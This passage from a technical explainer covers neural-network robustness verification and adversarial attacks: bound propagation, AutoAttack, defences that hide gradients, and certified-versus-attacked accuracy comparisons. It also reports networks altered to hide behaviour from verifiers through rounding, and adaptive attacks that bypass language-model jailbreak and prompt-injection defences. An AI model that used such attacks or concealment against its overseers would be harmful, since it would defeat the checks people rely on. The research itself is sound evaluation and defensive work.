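The more practical obstacle is size, because the construction in the approximation theorem needs a network that grows exponentially with the size of the function's domain. Wang and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no efficient construction exists. Depth also matters, as Mirman and colleagues show with points spaced two units apart and labeled alternately 1 and −1. With nine or more such points, there is no one-hidden-layer network with exactly the right output at each point for which interval propagation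 can prove all the labels even up to a radius of 0.5, halfway to the midpoints. One hidden layer is enough to classify the same points robustly, so in this case requiring an interval proof rules out networks that would have worked.

### How looseness grows with depth and radius

The slack in a linear relaxation can build up from layer to layer. Papamichail and colleagues study the extreme case, in which the upper line of the relaxation replaces every ReLU. This makes the whole network a single linear function, and they measure how far its output can be from the original network's output at the same input.

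When a line overstates a unit's output, each later layer multiplies the error by its weights and by the slopes of its own lines. If the combined factor is 1.5 per layer, the error grows about 58-fold over ten layers. If the factor is 0.5, the error shrinks to about a thousandth of its original size. The paper's lower and upper limits on the error both grow exponentially with depth if weights times slopes are at least 1 in size in every layer. Exponential growth therefore requires large enough weights as well as depth, and training for small weights can prevent it.

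This was tested on 30 random networks, the first with one hidden layer and each later one with one more. Each layer had between 2 and 100 units, and the weights were random numbers between −1 and 1. The error grew exponentially with depth. Larger outputs in deeper networks explain only part of this growth, because the average error also rose steadily as a share of the largest possible output. The averages are hard to interpret, though, because the relaxation was built for inputs within 0.025 of zero, while the test inputs were drawn from −1 to 1, where the relaxation's lines need not hold. The calculated lower limit is more reliable because it depends only on the error at the input zero.

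They tested the effect of the radius on two small trained networks, one with 32 hidden units for handwritten digits and one with 96 for clothing. The average error grew roughly in proportion to the radius. The two-input network behaves the same way. If both inputs range from −r to r, the true maximum is 2r, linear relaxation gives 3r and interval propagation gives 4r, so the gap between bound and truth grows linearly with r while their ratio stays the same.

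The effect on the predicted label was much more abrupt. The fully relaxed network chose the same labels as the original at small radii, but agreement fell quickly as the radius grew. From a radius of 0.5 (with pixels scaled from 0 to 1), the two networks almost always chose different labels. That radius is far larger than the usual 8/255, or about 0.03, so the result is more of a concern for large input regions than for standard tests.

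These errors can also be larger than the slack in a worst-case bound. In the small network, the relaxed output x1 + 2 differs from f by 2 at the input (0, 0), but its maximum exceeds the maximum of f by only 1. A relaxation can be far off at some inputs without loosening the bound, because the bound depends only on the relaxation's maximum.

### Tighter bounds for larger networks

So far, each input has had its own limits. An attacker may instead have one limit on all the changes combined, so that their squares add up to at most ρ². The allowed inputs then form a ball of radius ρ.

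*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains why CROWN gives loose bounds on balls. CROWN chooses its lines to be valid on the smallest box around the ball, and in n dimensions the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, √n is about 55. Even in two dimensions, ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) is at most √2 on a disc of radius 1 but reaches 2 at a corner of the surrounding square.

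Semidefinite programming, an optimisation method that tracks how pairs of units vary together, gives much tighter bounds. But its running time grows with roughly the cube of the number of units, so it is impractical above about 10,000 units. SDP-CROWN combines part of this method with CROWN. It keeps CROWN's slopes but recalculates the constant term so that the linear bound has to hold only on the ball. This adds one parameter per layer and can tighten the bound by a factor of up to √n.

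A similar correction makes the bound on f exact. The pairs (x1 + x2, x1 − x2) that the input square can produce fill a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). CROWN's lines have to hold on the whole box around this diamond. If they only had to hold on the diamond, the upper bound x1 + 2 could be lowered to x1 + 1, because f never exceeds x1 + 1 there. This reduces the maximum of the bound from 3 to 2 without any splitting.

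The largest network in the SDP-CROWN experiments classifies CIFAR-10 images and has about 65,000 units and 2.47 million parameters. SDP-CROWN certified 63.5 percent of the test images, taking 73 seconds for each. α-CROWN certified 2.5 percent and β-CROWN 5 percent. A crude calculation that multiplies the layers' Lipschitz constants certified 47.5 percent. Training had kept the network's Lipschitz constant small, which helps explain why this calculation did better than α-CROWN and β-CROWN.

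On networks without such training, SDP-CROWN is much weaker. It encloses the possible values at each layer in an ellipsoid whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes, but multiplying by a weight matrix usually tilts the true shape. An untilted ellipsoid that contains a thin, tilted one has to be much too wide in some directions. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fixed part of this problem by keeping the tilted shape as an extra constraint. Its method also adjusts the slopes, not just the constants. To keep the computation manageable, it replaces a condition on a large matrix with a stricter one that is easier to check.

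They tested it on five networks that had no Lipschitz training, each with about 4,800 to 6,200 ReLU units, and added the tilted shape only at the first layer. The table gives certified accuracy in percent. The last column is attacked accuracy, which no certified accuracy can exceed. β-CROWN and the version with splitting had a time limit of 150 seconds per image.

| Network | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine image | Affine image with splitting | Attacked accuracy |
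|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary training | 3 | 29.5 | 42 | 69 | 86.5 | 98 |
| Digits, adversarial training | 0 | 2.5 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 5 | 24 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 61.5 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 0.5 | 12.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 49 | 63.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 14.5 | 37.5 | 42 | 53 |

The second row shows how misleading a low certified accuracy can be. A reader who saw only the β-CROWN result might conclude that almost every digit was open to attack, when at least 96.5 percent were safe. The columns differ only in which verifier was used on the same network.

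On CNN-A-Adv, the best version certified 49 percent of the images, and the network misclassified another 36.5 percent, either as given or under attack. The remaining 14.5 percent were undecided. The method took an average of 49 seconds per image. On the 65,000-unit network with a small Lipschitz constant, the new method with splitting certified 70.5 percent of the images, and accuracy under attack was 72.5 percent, so the exact worst-case accuracy is between those two figures.

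These networks are still tiny by current standards. Llama-3.1-8B has more than 3,000 times as many parameters as the largest. The new method also works only on ReLU networks, and Chiu and colleagues leave other activation functions and architectures to future work.

### Proofs about real numbers and computers that round

All the methods above bound an idealised network that calculates with exact real numbers. A deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so the computer rounds after almost every step. Because of this rounding, the result can depend on the order of the steps. In the common 64-bit format, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, because 2^53 + 1 rounds back to 2^53. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives the correct answer of 1.

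*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) argues that rounding in the deployed network undermines the guarantees of current verifiers. Careful verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but they bound the output the network would give in exact arithmetic. The deployed output also depends on the number format, the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the computer processes at once. On parallel hardware, the order of additions can change from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues prove that the bounds from interval propagation may not contain the deployed output if the verifier assumes one order and the computer uses another. The guarantee holds if the order is fixed and the verifier follows it with the same precision and rounding rules.

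They also tested eight well-known verifiers, in ten configurations, on versions of a digit-reading network altered so that their behaviour depended on how the computer did the arithmetic. One version classified 98 percent of test images correctly at one precision and 0.1 percent at another. Every configuration missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the altered networks. This proves that none of the verifiers is sound for deployed networks in general, which matters if the supplier of a network might be dishonest. The test does not estimate how often proofs fail for ordinary networks, where nobody has arranged for rounding errors to have large effects.

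Rounding can push even the small network's output above its exact bound. Suppose a computer stores the two hidden units in the 32-bit format, rounding each to the nearest available number, and adds them in the 64-bit format. Take x1 = 1 and x2 = 1.25 × 2^−24. The computer rounds x1 + x2 up to 1 + 2^−23 and x1 − x2 to 1 − 2^−24, and their sum is 2 + 2^−24. The claim "f is never above 2" is true of the idealised network but false on this computer, by about 0.00000006. An error of that size is far too small to make the claim "f is never above 2.5" false.

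## Why does searching for failures give a bound in the other direction?

Searching for failures gives a lower bound on a network's worst-case value, because every failure the search finds comes from a real input. The worst case may still be far higher, because the search may have missed the worst inputs. Accuracy measured under attack can therefore overstate robustness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that one successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

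These bounds are easy to combine. Anyone can run several attacks on the same input and keep the worst result, and adding an attack never loosens the bound.

### Following the gradient

Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at a random point in the perturbation box and repeats one update:

new x = Proj(x + α·sign(g))

Here g is the gradient, the list of the loss's slopes, and α is the step size. Proj moves any coordinate that has left the box back to the nearest limit. Researchers usually run the attack from several random starting points and keep the worst result. For example, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used 20 steps, three starting points and a step size of a quarter of the perturbation radius.

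The small network f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) shows why restarts matter. From (−0.2, 0.5), only the first unit is on and both slopes are 1, so PGD raises both inputs until they reach (1, 1), where f has its maximum of 2. From (−0.5, 0.2), both units are off and both slopes are 0, so PGD stays there and returns 0. Both units are off in a quarter of the square, and PGD reaches 2 from almost everywhere else. One random start fails a quarter of the time, but ten random starts all fail only about once in a million runs. In a large network, nobody knows how much of the box consists of regions where PGD gets stuck like this.

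### A fixed set of attacks

Researchers who proposed a defence (a change to a network or its training intended to make it resist attacks) used to choose the attack that tested it. So if two defences had different accuracies under attack, one network might have been more robust, or one attack weaker.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, removed this choice with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the standard loss and the other using a loss that doesn't change when all the network's scores are multiplied by a constant. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. An image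 counts towards the final accuracy only if the network still classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

They tested 49 networks from recent papers. Of these, 48 had lower accuracy than the original papers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10 percentage points and 8 by more than 30. The table gives accuracy in percent for four CIFAR-10 networks, named after the researchers who proposed them, at a perturbation radius of about 8/255.

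| Network | No attack | PGD, standard loss | PGD, rescaled loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Zhang and Xu | 90.25 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 | 68.7 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

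PGD with the standard loss would make Pang's network look like the most robust of the four, even though every test image has an error nearby. Overconfidence is one known cause of such failures. When a network gives the right label a probability very close to 1, the standard loss is so flat that the computer rounds its slopes to zero. Croce and Hein found another network on which nearly all the slopes were zero for this reason. Dividing that network's scores by a constant left its labels unchanged but made PGD work much better.

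The common test also changed the ranking of the defences. Zhang and Xu's network had the highest reported accuracy of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at exactly 8/255, but it came 17th under AutoAttack. Madry's network, which used adversarial training (training on images that an attack has altered), lost only three points.

Researchers now usually measure robustness with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) draws on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that lists AutoAttack results for 186 networks. The most robust CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 keeps 75.28 percent accuracy. This figure is still an upper bound, and Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard has a separate entry for each network's best known accuracy, which can include results from other attacks.

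### Defences that hide the gradient

Suppose we round the output of f to the nearest thousandth. The worst-case value is still 2, but the graph is now a staircase, flat except at the jumps. PGD finds a slope of zero, stays at its starting point and returns the output there, which is about 2/3 on average. The attack now fails, although the network is no safer. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues give a similar example and note that an attacker could still estimate the slope by comparing outputs at different points.

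Many published defences worked in much the same way, often without their designers realising it. Athalye and his co-authors examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that were said to resist attackers with full access to the network but came without proofs. Seven relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the slopes were missing or wrong, varied randomly between runs, or vanished or exploded over a very long calculation. The researchers got around this by substituting a smooth approximation for the problematic part, averaging slopes over many random runs, or rewriting the problem in other variables. They broke six of the seven defences completely, leaving accuracies between 0 and 9 percent, and one partly, leaving 55 percent. The other two, which did not hide gradients, used forms of adversarial training and kept accuracies of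 47 and 15 percent.

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with tests against attacks designed for them. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen from leading conferences and broke every one. One of them, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to an image alter which outputs survive, so the loss changes abruptly and its slope at any single point is a poor guide for an attack. Its designers had reported 50.0 percent accuracy for a version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the slope over 20,000 random points around each image, and 100 steps of this attack reduced the accuracy to 0.16 percent. Xiao's network in the table uses the same defence, so AutoAttack's 18.50 percent was probably also much too high. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that a good attack has to be tailored to each defence and can't be fully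 automated.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty published defences that later work showed to be ineffective. Recent re-evaluations mostly continue the pattern, including those of purification defences, which use an image generator to clean each image before classifying it. DiffPure, one of the best known, does this in dozens of steps. Computing the gradient through all of them takes a great deal of memory (*ADBM*, 2024), so earlier tests often used approximations. When *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) computed exact gradients and averaged them over the defence's randomness, DiffPure's accuracy fell from a claimed 70.64 percent to 55.96 percent, and that of a similar defence, GDMP, fell from 90.10 to 40.97 percent.

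Some defences do withstand attack. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct images. One had only hidden its gradients, but versions that produce more realistic images lost little accuracy, even though the attacks used their true gradients. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found similar failures in defences against attacks that reconstruct private training data from a model. Some had only made the gradients harder to follow, and simple changes to the attacks recovered substantially more data.

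The choice of images matters as well as the choice of attack, because attacked accuracy is an average over test images. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, looked for a network's weakest spots by giving wrong labels to 1 percent of its training images, chosen because they were already close to being misclassified. After adversarial training, they took the images whose wrong label the network had learned and searched for a small change that would restore the right one. This worked for 91.10 percent of them, while an ordinary attack succeeded on 36.82 percent of correctly classified test images. Some of that gap is expected, because restoring the right label is consistent with everything else the network has learned. Still, the result shows that some images can be far easier to attack than the average test image.

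Language models follow the same pattern. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that stronger attacks tailored to each defence bypass defences against jailbreaks (requests designed to make a model break its rules) and prompt injections (instructions planted in material that the model reads). *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) mentions one re-evaluation of this kind that broke 12 defences and another that broke eight. In November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues reported in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that human testers may be reaching a plateau, especially on Google's Gemini models. But a more capable automated attacker still succeeded reliably, even against models that had looked robust on public benchmarks. The planted instructions asked for harmless actions, so the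 test measured whether models follow instructions from the wrong source, not whether they would do something dangerous.

AI can also carry out some attacks on image classifiers. In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, language-model agents together broke 37 percent of real defences and 87 percent of simplified textbook ones. As these agents improve, the accuracy of old networks under attack may keep falling even though the networks stay the same.

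### Signs of a weak search

The true worst case has to obey some simple rules, and an attack whose results break them must be missing something. Athalye and his co-authors list five warning signs, which amount to the following checks:

- **More steps must not do worse.** If a one-step attack beats a longer one, the longer one has probably got stuck.
- **A larger radius must not reduce success.** A larger box contains the smaller one, so it contains every failure found there.
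- **Unlimited changes must always succeed.** An attacker who can turn any image into any other can cause an error every time.
- **Attacks without gradients must not beat attacks with them.** Someone with full access to a network can also run any attack that uses only its outputs, or a transfer attack, which tries out bad inputs found on a different network.
- **Random sampling must not find failures that the gradient attack misses.**

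These checks would have exposed several of the failures above. On Pang's network, Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced accuracy to 35.82 percent, while PGD with the standard loss reduced it only to 89.48 percent. For the rounded version of f, a hundred random draws usually find an output above 1.9, but PGD from one starting point typically returns a much lower one. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that one defence's own tests had not reduced accuracy to zero on handwritten digits, even at a radius of 0.5. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, that radius is large enough to turn every digit into the same plain grey. Such failures can also have accidental causes. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) traced zero gradients in networks that read marks on ballots to the limited precision of computer arithmetic. On another network in the study, attack success did not rise steadily with the radius.

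Passing the checks proves much less than failing them. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although some defences that hide gradients show none of them. For example, *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which introduced DiffPure, found that Square Attack was less effective than AutoAttack and took this as direct evidence that hidden gradients were not a problem. The later tests with exact gradients still lowered DiffPure's accuracy by almost 15 points. A search that appears to run smoothly is no guarantee either. Durgule recorded every step of PGD on 3,000 clothing images per network, and the loss curves looked similar for adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies.

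*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) automates checks of this kind. Its software measures the average gradient size, the gap between attacks with and without gradients, and how much the gradient changes when small random noise is added. It reports hidden gradients if at least two of these exceed set thresholds. The full screening procedure detected 92 percent of 12 cases known to hide gradients. The gradient-size check flagged two of ten CIFAR-10 networks from the leaderboard, with AutoAttack accuracies of 60.27 and 43.21 percent.

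The two flags are only weak evidence that the published accuracies are wrong. Both flagged networks had a large average gradient, but that may only mean they are easy to attack, and they were the least robust of the ten. Hidden gradients can also be tiny. The rounded version of f has a gradient of zero, so it would pass this check. Talluri also tuned the thresholds on the same leaderboard. The flags are still a good reason to try stronger attacks on these two networks.

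Auto-ART also tested the ten networks against other kinds of perturbation. Under the worst kind for each network, accuracy was on average 23.5 points lower than under the usual box. The allowed inputs were different, so this drop doesn't mean that the original search was weak.

### What a clean random test supports

Random testing is the weakest search, because it uses neither gradients nor the results of earlier trials. Its advantage is that finding no failures supports a claim about how often they occur.

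Suppose each trial fails with probability p, and we run n independent trials. The probability that none fails is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−np) because 1 − p is never more than e^(−p). This bound falls to 0.05 when np equals ln 20, or just under 3. So if p were 3/n or more, a test with no failures would happen less than 5 percent of the time. After such a test, we can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

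With n = 1,000, the limit is 0.3 percent. If the failure rate were exactly 0.3 percent, the probability of finding no failures in the test would be 0.997^1000, or about 4.96 percent. The limit is not very reassuring for a widely used system, since a model that receives a million queries a day could still fail almost 3,000 times a day. Supporting a claim that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

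The rule also assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the tests, but an adversary need not choose inputs from that distribution. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) considers an attacker who watches the certification and then switches behaviour.

Even when the assumptions hold, the rule does not bound the maximum. Suppose we draw 1,000 uniform inputs for f and count any output above 1.999 as a failure. The true failure rate is about 0.025 percent, so the test finds no failures about 78 percent of the time. We would then correctly conclude that failures are rarer than 0.3 percent, but we would be wrong to conclude that f never exceeds 1.999.

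Here the maximum exceeds the threshold by only 0.001, but the gap could be any size. Suppose a second network matches f except on a square with sides of 0.002, where its output rises to a peak of 1,000. One uniform draw in a million lands on that square, so 1,000 draws miss it 99.9 percent of the time. Raising the peak to a billion would not change the test results or the 3/n limit. To infer anything about the peak's height from the sample, we would need further assumptions about how rare outputs behave.

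Combining the rule with an attack bounds only that attack's success rate. If an attack fails on 1,000 randomly chosen images, we can say with 95 percent confidence that it would succeed on fewer than 0.3 percent of such images, but a stronger attack might succeed on all of them.

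## Can the gap between proved and attacked accuracy reverse a ranking?

Yes, one network can do better under attack while another has the higher certified accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares two training methods, CC-Dist and its own AD-CERT. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, the CC-Dist network was 1.6 percentage points more accurate under attack, but its certified accuracy was 5.4 points lower. Each network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack, and the two ranges overlap, so these figures don't show which network is more robust.

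### When two ranges prove an order

A network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its attacked accuracy. One network is therefore certain to be more robust than another if its certified accuracy is greater than the other's attacked accuracy. If neither network meets this condition, either could be the more robust one.

Comparing the networks image by image doesn't give a sharper rule. For each network, an image is either proved safe, broken or undecided. R1 − R2 is smallest when all of network 1's undecided images are unsafe and all of network 2's are safe, and it then equals C1 − A2. Settling more cases takes new information, such as a longer verifier run, a stronger attack or a proved link between the two networks.

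We can sometimes rank two networks by robustness without attacking either, because robust accuracy can't exceed accuracy on unaltered images. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, the AD-CERT network has a certified accuracy of 28.19 percent at a radius of 1/255. A network trained on interval bounds alone classifies only 26.77 percent of the unaltered images correctly, so the AD-CERT network must be more robust at that radius.

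Proved and attacked accuracy have to be measured on the same images. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), which introduced CC-Dist, reports a certified accuracy of 32.6 percent and an attacked accuracy of 32.30 percent for one TinyImageNet network. Certified accuracy can't exceed attacked accuracy on the same images, but the certified figure here covers only the first 500 test images. A proved ranking also holds only for the test images, and a small lead could disappear on new ones.

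### A robust teacher and a provable student

AD-CERT starts with a teacher, a network that has already had adversarial training. A student with the same seven-layer architecture then learns to minimise

(1 − α)·D + α·U.

D measures how far the student's label probabilities on an attacked image are from the teacher's on the original image. U is an upper bound on the student's loss, calculated by interval bound propagation. The first term trains the student to match the teacher, and the second makes the student easier to verify. The weight α was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 0.01 at 2/255.

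Melis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on each correctly classified image and tried to certify the ones that were still classified correctly afterward. They began with interval propagation and moved to slower verifiers only when the faster ones failed, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table gives the student's results and the teacher's attacked accuracy, in percent. Melis and colleagues put the teacher's certified accuracy at about 0 in every row.

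| Test and radius | Teacher, attacked | Student, attacked | Student, certified | More robust network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 98.97 | 98.55 | 98.53 | Open |
| Digits, 0.3 | 93.83 | 94.64 | 93.98 | Student |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.41 | 68.39 | 65.08 | Open |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.99 | 36.69 | 35.84 | Open |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 33.16 | 31.14 | 28.19 | Open |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the student's true robust accuracy is between 35.84 and 36.69 percent, while the teacher's is between about 0 and 41.99 percent. The teacher could therefore be more robust than the student by up to 6.15 points or less robust by up to 36.69 points.

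The teacher is probably more robust than the student. For the student to be ahead, AutoAttack would have to have missed successful attacks on the teacher for at least another 5.3 percent of the images, and ordinary adversarial training has mostly held up well against stronger attacks. This judgement rests on attack results, and the teacher's certified accuracy of zero is not evidence for or against it.

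The ranking is proved only for the digits at 0.3, where the student's certified accuracy exceeds the teacher's attacked accuracy by 0.15 points, or 15 images in 10,000. The lead is small, but no future attack or verifier can reverse the ranking on these images.

The zeros for the teachers come from only the first ten images of each test, none of which Melis and colleagues certified within the time limit. At 8/255, AutoAttack succeeds on more than half of all images, so perhaps only four of the ten could have been certified. A full test would have taken about seven weeks on one machine, at 1,000 seconds for each of the roughly 4,200 images that withstand the attack.

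De Palma tested similar teachers on 500 images each, with up to 600 seconds per image. The verifier certified 0.0 percent of images on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 1.2 percent at 2/255, which supports the smaller test, but it certified 17.4 percent on TinyImageNet. At that rate, ten randomly chosen images would all fail certification about 15 percent of the time, so ten failures are weak evidence that a teacher's certified accuracy is near zero.

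### Two methods that trade places

CC-Dist also trains a student from an adversarially trained teacher, but the student imitates the teacher's internal features instead of its label probabilities. It also uses interval bounds in the imitation term, whereas AD-CERT keeps them separate. Melis and colleagues trained both methods with the same teacher and tested them with the same verifier. The ranges run from certified to attacked accuracy, in percent. (The AD-CERT figures differ slightly from those above because they come from a separate comparison.)

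| Test and radius | AD-CERT | CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 65.20 to 68.38 | 59.80 to 69.97 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.60 to 36.46 | 34.55 to 35.69 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 27.68 to 30.68 | 23.57 to 32.66 |

At 2/255, the range between certified and attacked accuracy for CC-Dist contains the whole range for AD-CERT. CC-Dist could therefore be up to 4.77 points more robust than AD-CERT or up to 8.58 points less robust. CC-Dist ranks higher by attacked accuracy and AD-CERT ranks higher by certified accuracy, but neither comparison proves which is more robust.

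At 8/255, AD-CERT leads CC-Dist on both measures, but their order is still open because AD-CERT's certified accuracy of 35.60 percent is just below CC-Dist's attacked accuracy of 35.69 percent, a difference of nine images in 10,000.

Melis and colleagues repeated the 8/255 comparison with four teachers. With two of them, AD-CERT's certified accuracy exceeded CC-Dist's attacked accuracy, by 0.41 and 0.08 points, which proves that the AD-CERT network was more robust in those two cases. With the other two teachers, it did not. They also trained three networks with each method, from different random starts. Mean certified accuracy for AD-CERT was 35.78 percent, and mean attacked accuracy for CC-Dist was 35.67 percent. This proves that the three AD-CERT networks are more robust on average than the three CC-Dist networks, but not that AD-CERT is the better method, because the lead of 0.11 points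 is smaller than the variation between random starts.

The 2/255 result depends heavily on who did the training. De Palma's own CC-Dist networks averaged 70.62 percent attacked accuracy and 64.43 percent certified accuracy. In the rerun by Melis and colleagues, attacked accuracy was only 0.65 points lower, but certified accuracy was 4.63 points lower. They acknowledge that better tuning and a different teacher might close part of the gap. Even with De Palma's figures, the ranges for the two methods overlap.

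### Bounding the difference directly

Differential verification bounds the difference between two networks' outputs on the same input, so it can use similarities between the networks that separate output ranges ignore. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) introduced the method with a simple example: one network computes 2.1x and another computes 2x, for x between −1 and 1. Their outputs differ by 0.1x, so the difference stays between −0.1 and 0.1. The separate output ranges, −2.1 to 2.1 and −2 to 2, only show that the difference lies between −4.1 and 4.1, because they don't account for both networks receiving the same x.

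ReluDiff pairs every unit in one network with the corresponding unit in the other and works through both networks in step. If paired units have values n and n′ and outgoing weights w and w′, then

w′n′ − wn = w′(n′ − n) + (w′ − w)n.

Both terms on the right are small if the networks are similar. ReLU never changes faster than its input, so the difference between two ReLU outputs lies between zero and the difference between their inputs. If the final range is too wide, the tool divides the input region and recomputes the range for each part.

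Bounding the difference between two networks can settle the order of their worst-case values when separate ranges don't. Take the small network f, whose output is the sum of two ReLU units, and a second network g that multiplies both units by 0.9 before adding them. An attack finds an output of 2 for f and interval propagation gives an upper bound of 4, so f's worst-case value lies between 2 and 4. The same methods place g's between 1.8 and 3.6, which overlaps with the range for f. But the hidden units are identical, so f − g is 0.1 times their sum, which interval propagation places between 0 and 0.4. So f is never below g, and its worst-case value is at least as large.

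Paulsen and colleagues developed the method to check that compressing a network barely changes its outputs. It proved 745 of 842 properties, while no other tool in the comparison proved more than 413. It also proved in under a second that two identical networks give the same output. DeepPoly, which is mathematically equivalent to CROWN, could not prove this, and another tool timed out after several hours.

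A bound on the difference between two classifiers' scores can extend a certificate from one to the other. Suppose no score differs by more than d between a network and its compressed version. One label's lead over another is a difference between two scores, so it changes by at most 2d. If a verifier proves that the right label always leads by more than 2d in the original network, the compressed network must also choose that label. Proving that one network has higher robust accuracy than another requires more, such as a proof that every image safe for the second is also safe for the first.

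The method is therefore unlikely to determine whether AD-CERT's teacher or student ranks higher. The two networks have the same architecture, but they started from different random weights and were trained on different objectives. There is no particular reason to expect units in the same position to be similar, so pairing them would help little.

*NeuroDiff* (2020) tightens the bounds by keeping linear formulas for the differences where ReluDiff had replaced them with fixed ranges. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) extends the bounds to the question of whether two classifiers always choose the same label. It also notes that deciding whether their outputs always stay within a given distance is coNP-complete, so this problem, like exact verification of a single network, probably has no method that is fast in every case. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of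 DNNs* (2026) and *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) extend the bounds to global robustness, which relates a single network's outputs on different inputs.

### Robust and easy to prove robust

A network's robustness depends only on its outputs over the allowed inputs, but how easy it is to prove robust also depends on how it calculates those outputs, which verifier checks it and how long the verifier may run.

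Two networks with identical outputs can differ completely in how easy they are to verify. Let p always output 1, and let

q(x) = 1 + 2·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1.

The last two terms cancel, so q also always outputs 1. Interval propagation treats them as unrelated quantities between 0 and 2, which gives q a lower bound of −1. So it can prove that p is always positive but can't prove the same for q, although the two are equally robust.

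A change in training can raise attacked accuracy while lowering certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues gradually reduced α, the weight on the interval bound. As they did, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply.

Which training method ranks higher therefore depends on what the network is for. The AD-CERT student provides guarantees for many individual inputs and its teacher for almost none, even if the teacher is more robust. A user who can accept the results of strong attacks instead of guarantees may prefer the teacher, which also classifies 73.55 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 53.69 percent for the student. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) criticises an earlier benchmark for tuning each method to a single trade-off between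 certified and ordinary accuracy, often one that favoured certified accuracy.

### Why looser bounds trained better networks

Certified training adjusts a network's weights to reduce an upper bound on its worst-case loss. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found that tighter bounds produced worse networks, even though a tighter bound is closer to the worst-case loss itself. They measured tightness by how much each bounding method could certify on one ordinary digit-reading network, across a range of radii. They then trained networks with each method and certified them with the same method at a radius of 0.3.

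| Bounding method | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 0.73 | 86.8 |
| hBox, intervals with some exact formulas | 1.76 | 83.7 |
| CROWN-IBP, intervals first and lines at the end | 2.15 | 75.4 |
| DeepZ, parallel lines around each ReLU | 3.00 | 69.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 |

hBox training reached a lower certified accuracy than interval training because it failed to find better weights that must exist. hBox is strictly tighter than interval propagation, so it certifies every image that interval propagation certifies on the same network. The best weights for interval propagation would therefore give at least as high a certified accuracy with hBox.

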